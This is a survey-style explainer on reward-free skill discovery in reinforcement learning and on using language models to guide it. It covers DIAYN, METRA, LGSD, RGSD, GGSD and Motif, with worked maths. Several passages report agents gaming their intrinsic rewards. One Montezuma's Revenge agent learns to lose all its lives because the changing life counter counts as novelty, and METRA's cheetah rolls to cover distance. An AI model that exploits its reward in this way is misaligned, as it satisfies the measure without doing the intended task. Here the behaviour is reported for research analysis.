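# Open-ended skill discovery in reinforcement learning guided by language models

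## Learning skills without a reward, and where diversity falls short

Skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a collection of behaviours, called skills, without anyone writing a reward for each one. The agent is a learning program that acts in an environment, usually a simulated robot body or a computer game. Skills include running, hopping, pushing a block and collecting a key. Early methods trained agents to make their skills differ from one another. Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models (models trained on large amounts of text) to steer the search towards behaviours that a person would recognise as meaningful. The open-ended version has no fixed final task, and the agent should keep finding new things it can learn to do.

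In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state $s$, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints or the image on a game screen, and chooses an action $a$, such as a set of motor torques or a button press. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ and returns a number, the reward. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode (one run from start to reset). In this sense the reward function defines the task, as Lintunen (2025) puts it in *VendiRL*. With a different reward function, the same agent in the same environment learns to do something else.

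Somebody has to write the reward function, which is easy for a game with a score but harder for a backflip. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but a formula for it has to specify how much rotation counts, how to trade height against a clean landing, and how to score a robot that throws itself on its back and slides. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, got simulated robots to run, hop, flip and glide without any task reward, and remarked that rewards that produce such behaviours are hard to design. The work also multiplies with the number of tasks, which Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, give as a reason for doing without hand-written rewards.

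### One policy, many skills

A skill-discovery method usually trains a single policy, $\pi(a\mid s,z)$, that takes a code $z$ as an extra input. The code can be a whole number from 1 to $N$ or a short vector of continuous values. The method draws $z$ at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. A skill is the policy with one particular code plugged in. After training, a user with a task in mind can try the codes and use the best one, with or without fine-tuning, or train a second policy, called a controller, that chooses which code to run for the next stretch of steps.

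During discovery the environment supplies no task reward, so the method has to generate its own, called an intrinsic reward. "Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN), by Eysenbach and colleagues, bases this reward on the idea that an observer who sees where the agent is should be able to tell which skill it is running.

The formal version uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write $H$ for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The mutual information between states $S$ and codes $Z$ is

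$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S).$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the code before anyone looks at the agent. DIAYN draws codes uniformly, which makes this term as large as it can be and keeps it constant. $H(Z\mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains after one look at the state. Written out as averages over the codes drawn and the states visited, the same quantity is

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid s) - \log p(z)\right].$$

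Computing $p(z\mid s)$, the true probability that code $z$ was running given state $s$, would mean summing over every skill and every state. DIAYN therefore trains a second network, the discriminator $q(z\mid s)$, to guess the code from the state. The swap is safe in one direction: the average of $\log q$ can never exceed the average of $\log p$, so the new expression is a lower bound on the mutual information, and it tightens as the discriminator improves. What stands inside the average becomes the reward:

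$$r = \log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z).$$

Training alternates between updating the discriminator to predict the code from the states visited and updating the policy to visit states where the discriminator predicts the code correctly. Both updates improve the discriminator's accuracy, so DIAYN avoids the instability of methods that train two networks against each other. Without the constant $\log p(z)$, every reward would be zero or negative, and the agent would learn to end episodes immediately in environments that allow it.

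Variational intrinsic control, an older method, also maximised mutual information, but only between the code and the final state, and it learned the distribution of codes instead of fixing it. Eysenbach and colleagues found that learning the distribution left most skills with too little training. Codes that already produced distinct behaviour were sampled more often, so they were trained more and soon crowded out the rest. A fixed uniform distribution samples every code equally often, so all of them continue to be trained.

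On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot confined to a vertical plane, DIAYN found skills for running forwards and backwards at various speeds, flipping and falling over. Falling over counted as a skill just as running did, because the discriminator could recognise both. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged Ant learned to jump and to walk along curves, but it learned no skill for walking in a straight line. A controller trained on top of these skills got the cheetah over hurdles and led the ant through five waypoints, tasks on which the standard algorithms in the comparison did poorly.

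### A millimetre or a metre

A small example shows what the DIAYN reward leaves out. Take four equally likely skills, so that $p(z) = 1/4$ for each. If the discriminator can only guess, then $q(z\mid s) = 1/4$ and the reward is $\log\tfrac14 - \log\tfrac14 = 0$. If it is 90 per cent sure of the right code, the reward is about 1.28. If it is certain, the reward is

$$\log 1 - \log \tfrac14 = \log 4 \approx 1.39,$$

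using natural logarithms, and no behaviour can earn more per step. Now suppose the four skills end at four points on a floor. With the points a metre apart, a good discriminator tells them apart perfectly and each skill earns 1.39. With the points a millimetre apart, a network that reads exact coordinates can still tell them apart perfectly, and each skill again earns 1.39. Moving the extra 999 millimetres brings nothing.

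Mutual information does not change when an invertible function stretches, shrinks or bends the states, so it does not measure how far apart two states are. Many sets of skills maximize mutual information, and training tends to settle on whichever is easiest to learn. When Park and colleagues ran DIAYN with continuous codes on Ant, the robot took up various postures but stayed in place.

Eysenbach and colleagues wrote that a slight difference in states makes skills distinguishable without making them diverse in a semantically meaningful way. To counter this, they added a bonus for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. If every skill scatters over several centimetres, four skills with end points a millimetre apart will overlap, and they have to separate before the discriminator can tell them apart. This pushes the skills outwards, but the effect fades once the scatter no longer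 causes confusion, however much of the floor remains unvisited.

In *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, Meier and Mujika (2022) estimated how much an agent's code reveals about its forward speed, which people care about in a walking robot. For DIAYN with the full list of sensor readings, the figure was 0.07 on both Ant and Humanoid, a two-legged body with many joints. When the discriminator received only horizontal velocity, the figure rose to 1.12 on Ant and 0.93 on Humanoid. With dozens of sensor readings available, the skills had become recognisable through a few that had little to do with locomotion.

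Restricting the discriminator's inputs is an effective fix, but it requires a person to know in advance which dimensions matter. An agent rewarded only for differences in position will neglect skills it could perform in place. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, a 2025 paper on legged robots, the designers still had to specify body height as an input to the diversity objective to obtain crawling.

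### Putting a distance into the objective

A different reply keeps all the dimensions and changes the quantity that the agent maximises. Mutual information compares two probability distributions: the joint distribution $p(s,z)$, in which states go with the codes that produced them, and the product $p(s)p(z)$, in which somebody has shuffled the pairs. It compares them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which registers whether the two overlap and ignores how far apart they lie. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, replaced that divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one would have to carry probability mass to turn one distribution into the other:

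$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z) = \mathcal W\big(p(s,z),\; p(s)p(z)\big).$$

Ozair and colleagues were working on image representations, where a similar shortcut had appeared. The network could satisfy the objective by finding one discernible difference between two pictures, and it learned nothing else about them. The Wasserstein version of the objective requires choosing a distance $d$ first. They wrote that this distance should encode prior beliefs about the task, a requirement that turned out to be useful for skill discovery.

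The measure becomes a usable reward in a few steps, which Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, set out. A standard duality theorem turns the Wasserstein distance into a search for a scoring function $f(s,z)$ that is high on true pairs and low on shuffled ones, under the condition that $f$ may not change faster than $d$ does. They take $f(s,z) = \phi(s)^\top z$, where $\phi$ is a network that maps each state to a vector of the same length as the code. If the codes average to zero, the shuffled term vanishes. Looking only at where an episode ends, and splitting the journey into its single steps, leaves

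$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^\top z\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le d(x,y).$$

The per-step reward is $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))\cdot z$. The code $z$ now acts as a direction in the space that $\phi$ defines, and the agent earns reward for moving along it. The constraint limits the total reward for an episode from $s_0$ to $s_T$ to at most $d(s_0,s_T)$ when $z$ has length one. Without it, $\phi$ could turn a small movement into a huge displacement.

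In the example with four skills, the codes now point north, south, east and west, and $d$ is ordinary distance on the floor in metres. A skill that ends one millimetre from the start earns at most 0.001. One that ends a metre away can earn 1, and one that keeps walking can earn more, so the reward is no longer capped at $\log 4$. The reward now depends on the choice of $d$, which is the main difference between three methods that all have Seohong Park as first author.

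LSD (Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, 2022) uses Euclidean distance between state vectors. It made Ant travel far in all directions, but it weighs every entry in the state vector equally. On a simulated Fetch robot arm with an object on a table, moving the arm alone already produces large distances, so LSD learned to wave the gripper about and ignored the object, as DIAYN did. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced CSD, which makes the distance depend on how hard a transition is for the agent to achieve. CSD fits a model of which next states usually follow from the current one and assigns large distances to transitions that are unlikely under the model. At first, arm movements are rare enough to be rewarded. Once they become routine, their reward shrinks and pushing the object earns more. The paper also proves that $d$ can be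 any non-negative function of two states, even one that isn't a proper distance, because the constraint implicitly converts it into a pseudometric (a distance that may be zero between two different states).

METRA measures the distance between two states by the fewest steps the agent can take from one to the other. It enforces this by requiring $\|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|\le 1$ for states one step apart. Adding these bounds along a route shows that the distance in $\phi$ between any two states is at most the number of steps between them. The number of steps does not depend on how the environment represents its states, so METRA also works from camera images, where Euclidean distance between pixels means little. Park and colleagues compared it with 11 earlier methods on five robot environments. Only METRA discovered varied locomotion for a four-legged robot and a humanoid from 64-by-64-pixel images.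 In these image-based tests, floors painted in different colours let the agent infer its location.

Why METRA works is in dispute. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) showed that METRA's rule for training $\phi$ approximates a known lower bound on mutual information, and that its policy reward amounts to mutual information plus an extra term that encourages exploration. The paper's simpler method, contrastive successor features, performed comparably to METRA on six control tasks. This weakens the case for using Wasserstein distances in particular, but the complaint about plain mutual information still holds, because the extra term was important for exploration in the paper's experiments.

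### Novelty that nobody asked for

Distance-maximising methods solve the millimetre problem, but the resulting behaviour may not be useful, because states that are far apart can be equally pointless while a small distance can separate success from disaster. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that may be standing or lying on its side at the same spot on the floor. These two states can be numerically close, even though the difference matters to anyone using the robot. METRA produces a cheetah that covers a lot of ground by rolling. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that unstructured flailing by a robot arm with many joints can score well on both distinguishability and coverage.

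The missing property is semantic diversity, which is difference in what behaviours mean to a person. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) illustrates it with football. Running and kicking the ball are two relevant skills. Sleeping and painting differ from both, and from each other, but contribute nothing to the game. A learner that finds forty ways of running forward has the opposite fault, because its skills are all relevant but amount to one kind of behaviour.

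The neural reward functions of Meier and Mujika give the clearest case of novelty-seeking going wrong, because their method otherwise works well. It learns skills one after another, without fixing their number in advance. A reward network maps the current observation to a number, which a policy learns to maximise. The method then runs that policy and labels the states it visits as negative, lets the agent act at random for a while, and labels the states it reaches as positive. The reward network trains on these labels and the negatives from all earlier skills, so it learns to reward states just beyond those the agent can already reach. A new policy then starts from what the old one learned, and the cycle repeats.

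The agent reached the far corner of a maze after roughly 40 rounds, whereas a random walk would need about $7\cdot10^{27}$ episodes on average. On Humanoid, the best of 50 skills scored 9,092 on the environment's own running reward, and an agent trained directly on that reward needed about 55 million steps to match it. Meier and Mujika chose that skill using the true reward, so the score shows that at least one skill ran well, but not how useful the other 49 were.

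They then turned to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and keys. The agent first learned to lose all its lives, because random play loses lives easily and each loss changes the life counter on the screen, which the method counts as a new state. From then on the agent explored with no lives left, so any mistake ended the episode. The method treated losing lives as a discovery like any other, so the two researchers, who knew what the counter meant, cut it out of the image. The agent then collected a key, opened a door and, after a few hundred skills, reached a fourth room. The researchers also observed that the first room alone offers enough variety for hundreds of distinct skills, so an agent could keep learning without ever leaving it.

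Every purely numerical measure of diversity involves a choice of this kind. Lintunen makes the choice explicit with the Vendi Score, a measure derived from ecology that counts the effective number of distinct items in a set. The user supplies a function for the similarity of two skills, and the score runs from 1, when all are alike, to $n$, when all $n$ are distinct. When similarity was measured by overlap in space, eight untrained skills scored 2.6 and eight skills trained on mutual information scored 7.6. Lintunen then used the score itself as the reward in a flat two-dimensional world and changed only the similarity function. Each function produced a set of skills that was diverse by its own measure. With one, the skills fanned out at different angles; with another, they pushed away from each other; and with a third, they differed in how widely they roamed.

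One way around this is to let a real task shape the skills from the start. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent called Wayfarer learns its skills while pursuing the game's own objective, whereas methods such as METRA are typically used to train the skills first and a controller afterwards. This makes the skills relevant to the task but requires a task reward again. Another way is to have people label behaviour as good or bad during training, as Luan and colleagues do, but human attention is limited. A third source of judgement is a language model, which has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about what matters.

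### Turning states into text, and the test worlds

A language model cannot use a robot's raw joint angles or a game's internal variables as directly as it uses a sentence. Most guided methods therefore include a captioner, a function that turns a state or event into text, such as "the gripper is 4 cm from the cube" or "you collected wood". The language model cannot judge anything the caption omits. Captioners range from a fixed template filled with numbers to a model that describes images.

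To compare texts numerically, researchers use embeddings. An embedding model maps each sentence to a vector, often with hundreds of entries, and its training places sentences with similar meanings in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the agreement of two directions:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. For example, the similarity of $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ is 0.6. Some models, the best known being CLIP, embed images and sentences in the same space, so we can compare a camera frame with a phrase such as "the robot is standing" without captioning the frame first.

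Experiments in this field use a handful of environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights monsters. Craftax is a much faster reimplementation that adds dungeon levels and more items and enemies. NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters, generates new levels for every game and has a very large number of interacting objects and rules. AI2-THOR simulates furnished household rooms in which an agent can pick up, open, slice or switch on objects. The simulated robots are mostly the cheetah, ant, humanoid and tabletop arm already described, and the agent receives either exact body measurements or camera images.

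### Where a language model can enter

In the objective of the distance-maximising methods, $d$ can be any non-negative function. Rho and colleagues use a language model to base $d$ on descriptions of the states, so two states are far apart if their descriptions differ in meaning.

A language model can also read descriptions of two outcomes and pick the better one. A reward function fitted to many such choices, called a preference reward, is then used to train the agent. Hussonnois and colleagues describe earlier skill-discovery methods that collected these comparisons from people. A language model can make them at a far lower cost per answer.

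Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, multiply METRA's reward by a score between 0 and 1 for how desirable each new state is. The underlying search for diversity is unchanged, but movement into unwanted states earns little or no reward.

A language model can propose goals instead of judging what the agent has done. Du and colleagues did this in 2023 in Crafter and a household simulator. The model suggested plausible goals, and the agent earned reward when the embedding of its current situation came close to the embedding of a suggestion.

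Finally, the model can write a program. In Eureka, a system from the same year, the program was a reward function in ordinary code, and an agent then trained from scratch on that reward. The program can also be the skill itself, code that acts directly in the environment and that later programs can call.

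## Measuring the difference between behaviours in words

Language Guided Skill Discovery (LGSD), the method of Rho and colleagues, replaces METRA's count of steps with a distance between descriptions of states. It keeps the rest of METRA, including the network $\phi$ and the reward for moving $\phi(s)$ in the direction of the code $z$.

### From a state to a distance

A short program called the state annotator first writes out the robot's state as text, for instance as a list of coordinates. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments) receives this text together with a prompt from the user, and ends its reply with a one-sentence description of the state. An embedding model from the Sentence-Transformer family then converts the description into a vector $e(s)$. The distance between two states is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors:

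$$d_{\text{lang}}(s,s') = 1 - \cos\big(e(s),e(s')\big).$$

It runs from 0, for identical descriptions, to 2. For every step from $s$ to $s'$, LGSD requires

$$\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\| \le d_{\text{lang}}(s,s').$$

In METRA, the right-hand side of the constraint is 1 for every step. In LGSD, it is zero when the language model's description stays the same from one state to the next. $\phi$ then cannot change and the step earns no reward, so the agent has to change the description to earn any.

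LGSD draws its codes from a Gaussian distribution. While the agent acts, a buffer stores every step with its reward and language distance. The method then updates $\phi$ to increase the reward, with a penalty for breaking the bound. The weight on this penalty rises as long as $\phi$ keeps breaking the bound. The policy trains on the same reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Asking a language model about every step of a simulation would be slow, so Rho and colleagues rounded the states to a grid and stored the replies for reuse. They also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero to keep the description of a given state consistent.

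### Why the distances do not add up

A proper distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Cosine distance breaks this rule. Suppose the descriptions of states A, B and C have embeddings that point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so A and B are 0.5 apart, and so are B and C. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so A and C are 1.5 apart, even though the route through B adds up to only 1.0.

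The theory behind the objective assumes a proper distance. The vectors that $\phi$ produces lie in ordinary space, where the triangle inequality holds. If $\phi$ respects the two bounds of 0.5, A and C can therefore be at most 1.0 apart, which is less than their nominal distance of 1.5.

Rho and colleagues therefore impose the bound only on adjacent states, meaning pairs that the agent can connect in a single step. Every pair in the training data is of this kind anyway. For all other pairs they define a second distance, the smallest total language distance along any route that the agent could take:

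$$\tilde d(x,y) = \inf_{\text{routes } x=s_0,\dots,s_T=y}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d_{\text{lang}}(s_t,s_{t+1}).$$

As in METRA, adding up the single-step bounds along a route gives $\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le\tilde d(x,y)$ for any two states the agent can connect. The new distance obeys the triangle inequality because it is the minimum over all routes, including those through a third state. In the example, if the agent can reach C from A only through B, the distance between A and C becomes 1.0.

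The proof assumes that $\tilde d(x,y)$ equals $\tilde d(y,x)$, which can fail when an action is irreversible, such as knocking a cube off a table. The proof is easy to fix, because the bound on a single step holds whichever of the two states comes first, so a route can include steps taken backwards.

A simpler repair is to take the square root of the language distance. For unit vectors, $\|u-v\|^2 = 2(1-\cos(u,v))$, so this square root is proportional to the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, which obeys the triangle inequality. The three distances in the example become 0.71, 0.71 and 1.22. The pseudocode in the LGSD paper effectively takes this square root, because it compares $d_{\text{lang}}$ with the square of $\|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|$, but the proof uses the unsquared norm.

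Rho and colleagues present their proof as an advantage over the 2023 method of Du and colleagues, whose reward also uses cosine similarity. The proof makes the objective coherent, but it would work equally well for a distance unrelated to meaning. It also shows that LGSD maximises the language distance travelled, which can differ from the distance between the first and last descriptions. If the embeddings go round a full circle in six steps of 60 degrees, the last description matches the first and their language distance is 0, but $\tilde d$ between the two states can be as large as 3 if the agent has no shorter route.

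### Steering with a prompt

The user's prompt determines which differences count. To keep Ant in the northern half of the plane, the user prompts the language model to give the robot's x and y position if y is at least zero, and otherwise to output only a fixed sentence stating that the robot is in the southern area. Each change of position in the north changes the description, but all southern states share one description, so walking further south earns no additional reward.

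The prompt for a Franka robot arm has two stages. While a cube on the table is in its original place, the description gives the distance between the gripper and the cube. The arm starts as far from the cube as possible, so it can change this description only by moving closer. Once the cube has moved, the description gives the cube's x and y position instead, and arm movements that leave the cube where it is no longer change the description. The switch itself probably helps too, because the first push replaces a sentence about distance with one about position, and these are likely to differ more than two sentences that differ only in their numbers.

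The designer has to plan both stages before training. Hussonnois and colleagues object that guidance fixed in advance, including a prompt, cannot adapt when the environment changes in unforeseen ways. In their method, a person sorts short clips of behaviour into relevant types or marks them as irrelevant during training, and the method rewards skills that fit a relevant type. However, the number of relevant types stays fixed throughout training, and in the experiments a program supplied the labels instead of a person.

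LGSD also uses language to select a skill after training. Earlier distance-maximising methods could compute the right code for a goal state $g$ from the direction of $\phi(g)-\phi(s)$, but they need the complete goal state. Someone who wants the cube in a certain place usually doesn't know how the arm should be positioned. LGSD therefore trains another network, $\psi$, to predict the code $z$ from the embedding of a description of a state the agent reached while using that code. The user can then write "The object is located at [0.3, 0.2]", and $\psi$ outputs a code for the policy. Rho and colleagues showed the arm pushing the cube to six positions this way without further training.

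### Experiments on the ant and the arm

For the ant, Rho and colleagues trained four agents, each with a prompt that restricted it to the northern, southern, eastern or western half of the plane. They drew 150 random codes for each agent, and the resulting paths spread over the intended half. The same restrictions worked less well on the arm, which pushed the cube into the intended half of the table but did not cover all of that half. Rho and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. An ant can walk the same way everywhere, whereas pushing a cube a long way often requires changing the point of contact and the force.

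In the main comparison, the arm had to learn to move the cube in any direction. The five baselines were DIAYN, DADS, LSD, CSD and METRA. Rho and colleagues trained every method four times with different random seeds and then sampled 200 skills. LGSD's skills moved the cube further on average than those of any baseline. They also pushed it across more of the table, measured in one-centimetre squares, and LGSD needed less training experience. LSD, CSD and METRA moved the cube at least somewhat, but DIAYN and DADS, which are both based on mutual information, did not.

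Plots of $\phi$ within episodes show that it changes most when the cube moves and stays constant when the cube is still. Rho and colleagues take this as a sign that language distance is a meaningful proxy for semantic difference. The plots confirm that $\phi$ follows the descriptions, but the prompt had already made the cube's position the main subject of those descriptions.

### How much the language model contributes

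Every baseline received all 16 numbers that describe the arm and the cube, with no indication of which ones mattered. Rho and colleagues write that they used no human knowledge to select parts of the state for any method. But LGSD's prompt makes such a selection in words. It singles out the distance to the cube and then the cube's position on the table, and specifies when to switch. Much of LGSD's advantage could come from this selection.

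A fairer test would give the same information to a method without a language model. LSD, for example, could apply ordinary distance to the gap between gripper and cube until first contact, and to the cube's coordinates afterwards. If it then moved the cube as far as LGSD did, the designer's two stages would explain LGSD's result. If it fell well short, the sentences and their embeddings would be contributing something beyond those stages. The comparison with five unguided baselines cannot distinguish between these explanations.

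The prompts require little judgement from the model. In the ant task, the model checks whether a coordinate is below zero and then either copies two numbers or writes a fixed sentence. In the arm task, it also calculates a distance. A few lines of code could produce the same descriptions from the annotator's output. Yang and colleagues kept the ant in the north by having a language model write a scoring function once, before training, instead of having it describe states throughout training.

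The annotator also adds human knowledge by supplying exact, labelled coordinates of the robot and the object, which a robot working from a camera would have to estimate. The simulator's Ant environment ends an episode when the torso drops below 0.31 m, and Rho and colleagues believe that this default rule encourages walking over rolling. The ant's upright gait is therefore weak evidence for language guidance.

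Another problem is that many of these descriptions differ only in their numbers, which embedding models may not distinguish. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models for this in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. Each item paired a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two answers that were identical except for the figure. A model passed if it placed the correct answer closer to the question than the wrong one. Average accuracy was 54%, against 50% for guessing. MiniLM-L6, from the same Sentence-Transformer family that LGSD uses, scored 50.6% on the basic version of the test.

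Deng and colleagues also embedded 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder, changing only the number, from 1 to 1,000. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger model, the similarity between sentences with neighbouring numbers was close to 1. The numbers alone were easier to tell apart, which suggests that the shared wording obscures the difference between them.

Deng and colleagues used financial sentences, so applying their findings to robots is an inference. LGSD only needs the embedding to change a little when the robot or cube moves, because it adds up these changes along the route. If every change of digits produces roughly the same small distance, the total is close to a count of the grid squares crossed. That would be enough to make the cube travel, but LGSD would then be measuring physical distance indirectly, along coordinates that the designer had picked. The embeddings do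 preserve the numbers to some extent, since $\psi$ learned to extract target positions from them.

The best evidence for using the language model is a demonstration with four objects, in which the arm learned to manipulate only the edible ones, a banana and a can of meat. The coordinates do not show which objects are edible, so that information came from the language model. The demonstration presents sample skills from a single training run, so it shows that such guidance is possible but not how reliably it works. A person could also have listed the edible objects in advance, although this becomes harder as the number of objects grows.

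### Bodies too complex to describe

LGSD's first author, Seungeun Rho, has since raised a different objection to the method. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) write that describing the explored states becomes "increasingly impractical as agent dimensionality grows". If each quantity takes ten values after rounding, two coordinates give 100 possible states to describe, so the language model's replies are easy to store and reuse. That paper represents the body of a Unitree G1 humanoid with 86 numbers, which give $10^{86}$ possible states. A robot will visit only a tiny fraction of these, but it will almost never visit the same one twice, so stored replies are of little use.

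This objection applies when a complex body's skills should differ in posture and movement, as a punch and a guard do. Someone then has to specify in words which of the many joint angles matter and when. A prompt about only a humanoid's position needs no more descriptions than one for an ant.

One alternative is to give the method recorded movements. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, argue that LGSD's guidance is too high-level for bodies with many joints. Their method, RGSD, starts from 20 motion-capture recordings of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. They test it on a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions. With METRA, this humanoid's arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random.

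Before the humanoid moves at all, RGSD trains an encoder $\mu(s)$ that maps each pose to a direction on a sphere. All poses from one recording should map to the same direction, and different recordings to different directions. The average direction of recording $m$ becomes its code, $z_m$. With the encoder frozen, DIAYN's reward for making the code recognisable turns into

$$r(s,z_m) = C + \kappa\,\mu(s)\cdot z_m,$$

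where $C$ and $\kappa$ are constants. The robot now earns most when its pose resembles those in the recording, so a reward designed for discovery has become one for imitation. Because all poses in a recording share a direction, the reward does not fix their order. RGSD therefore also ends an episode when the body strays too far from the recorded movement.

To find new skills, RGSD uses random directions as codes during part of its training. It uses the same policy as for imitation and starts each episode from a recorded pose. A second encoder can adapt to the new behaviour, but a penalty keeps it close to the frozen one. The recordings contained a single sidestep to the right, but the humanoid learned to sidestep along curves in several directions. It also learned to punch at targets in new positions.

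In one test, the humanoid had to reach goals in a 20-by-20-metre arena while moving sideways or backwards. RGSD kept to the required style even when this meant a long detour. CALM, an imitation method trained on the same recordings, ended up running forwards instead. The recordings of sideways and backwards movement contained no turns, so imitation alone was not enough. However, RGSD's new skills are variations on recorded ones, and Rho and colleagues leave combinations such as walking while punching to future work.

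RGSD builds on DIAYN because METRA's reward fails for repetitive movement. After a full stride, a walking robot is back in almost the same pose. If it observes only its own body, its start and end states are nearly identical, so $\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)$ is close to zero and the stride earns almost no reward. Adding the robot's position or a clock to the state removes the repetition, but the policy then concentrates on these additions instead of the movement. LGSD uses the same reward and would face the same problem on a robot that doesn't observe its location. The LGSD paper suggests describing whole trajectories instead of single states, so that a stride could be described as walking.

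Recordings take effort to collect, and they largely determine which skills the robot learns. The 2026 paper replaces them with the rules of a game. In Game-Guided Skill Discovery (GGSD), two simulated robots, each controlled by two policies, compete at sumo, fencing, air hockey or boxing. The upper policy observes the whole game and picks one of five or six skills every ten steps. The lower policy carries out the skill, using only observations of the robot's own body. Both receive reward for doing well in the game, and the lower one also gets a DIAYN-style bonus for making its skills recognisable. The opponents are earlier versions of the same agent, so they improve as it does.

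In Rho and colleagues' view, the bonus assigns behaviours to codes, while the game determines which behaviours are worth having. Boxing produced skills for walking, punching and raising the arms in a guard. Switching between skills added moves such as leaning back and then using the momentum to punch harder.

After training, a person can replace the upper policy and trigger the skills with keys. Five people, two of whom had worked on the paper, steered the ant and the humanoid through mazes and used the ant to push a cube, although none of the games had involved a maze or a cube. After at most five minutes of practice, they had an average success rate of at least 84% on each of the three tasks.

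To compare GGSD with earlier methods, Rho and colleagues used LGSD's distance as a test. A model that can interpret video described a five-second clip of each skill, and the score was the average cosine distance between the descriptions. Any pair that included a skill with "no semantic meaning" scored zero. The test needs only five or six descriptions per trained agent, so it avoids most of the computation that makes language distance impractical during training. GGSD scored about twice as high as the best baseline on the ant and the humanoid, and 28% higher on the arm. The baselines were DIAYN, DADS and METRA, none of which uses guidance, so the result does not show whether games guide skill discovery better than descriptions or recordings do.

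The rules of a game are also more complex than they sound. The reward for boxing has eleven components, including terms for facing the opponent, approaching it and keeping the joints away from their limits. Skill discovery was supposed to make writing such components unnecessary, although one set of rules yields several skills. Each game also limits what a robot can learn, and Rho and colleagues note that a robot that learns by boxing is unlikely to acquire dexterous manipulation.

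## Turning a language model's preferences into rewards

LGSD's distance measures how much two descriptions differ, but it doesn't indicate which is better. Finding a hidden door and falling ill could be equally distant from standing in a corridor. A preference reward gives the preferred outcome a higher score. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) fitted such a reward to a language model's choices and used it to train agents in NetHack.

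NetHack suits Motif because the game prints short messages, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens.", on 10 to 20% of its screens. These messages serve as captions, so Motif needs no captioner. A language model first compares pairs of messages, a small network then learns a reward function from these comparisons, and finally an agent trains on that reward.

### Comparing pairs of messages

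Motif first needs a dataset of game screens. To collect it, Klissarov and colleagues trained ten standard NetHack agents for a billion steps each to maximise the game score, and saved 100 episodes from each agent after every 100 million steps. This gave them about ten million observations from agents of varying ability, and they drew 500,000 pairs of observations from this set.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight language model, received both messages in each pair. The prompt contained instructions to recall information about NetHack, analyse both messages, and name the one more likely to bring progress, or neither. It also included a hint to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. A short program searched the reply for the verdict. In the 5 to 10% of cases where the two messages were identical,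 the program recorded a tie without querying the model.

In one comparison, the model preferred a message about a staircase and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone", which appears when the player bumps into rock. Its reason was that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. The message described a staircase going up, so the reasoning was wrong, but the choice was still sensible. The model gave no preference between "It's solid stone" and an empty message.

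### Fitting a reward function to the answers

The answers compare two messages, whereas an agent needs a number for the one it has just seen. Motif therefore trains a network $r$ that assigns a number to each observation $o$. It relates these numbers to the answers through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. The probability of preferring observation $o_1$ to observation $o_2$ is

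$$P(o_1\succ o_2)=\frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)}+e^{r(o_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(o_1)-r(o_2))}}.$$

If the rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Since only the gap matters, rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 0.73. The comparisons therefore don't determine the reward's zero point. Motif sets it afterwards by subtracting the average reward, and then divides by the standard deviation.

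Training adjusts the network to make the language model's answers as probable as possible. The loss for a pair is $-\log P$ of the answer given. With the rewards above, it is 0.31 if the model chose the first message and 1.31 if it chose the second, in which case training pushes the two rewards towards the opposite order. For a tie, Motif takes the average of the two losses:

$$-\tfrac12\log P(o_1\succ o_2)-\tfrac12\log P(o_2\succ o_1).$$

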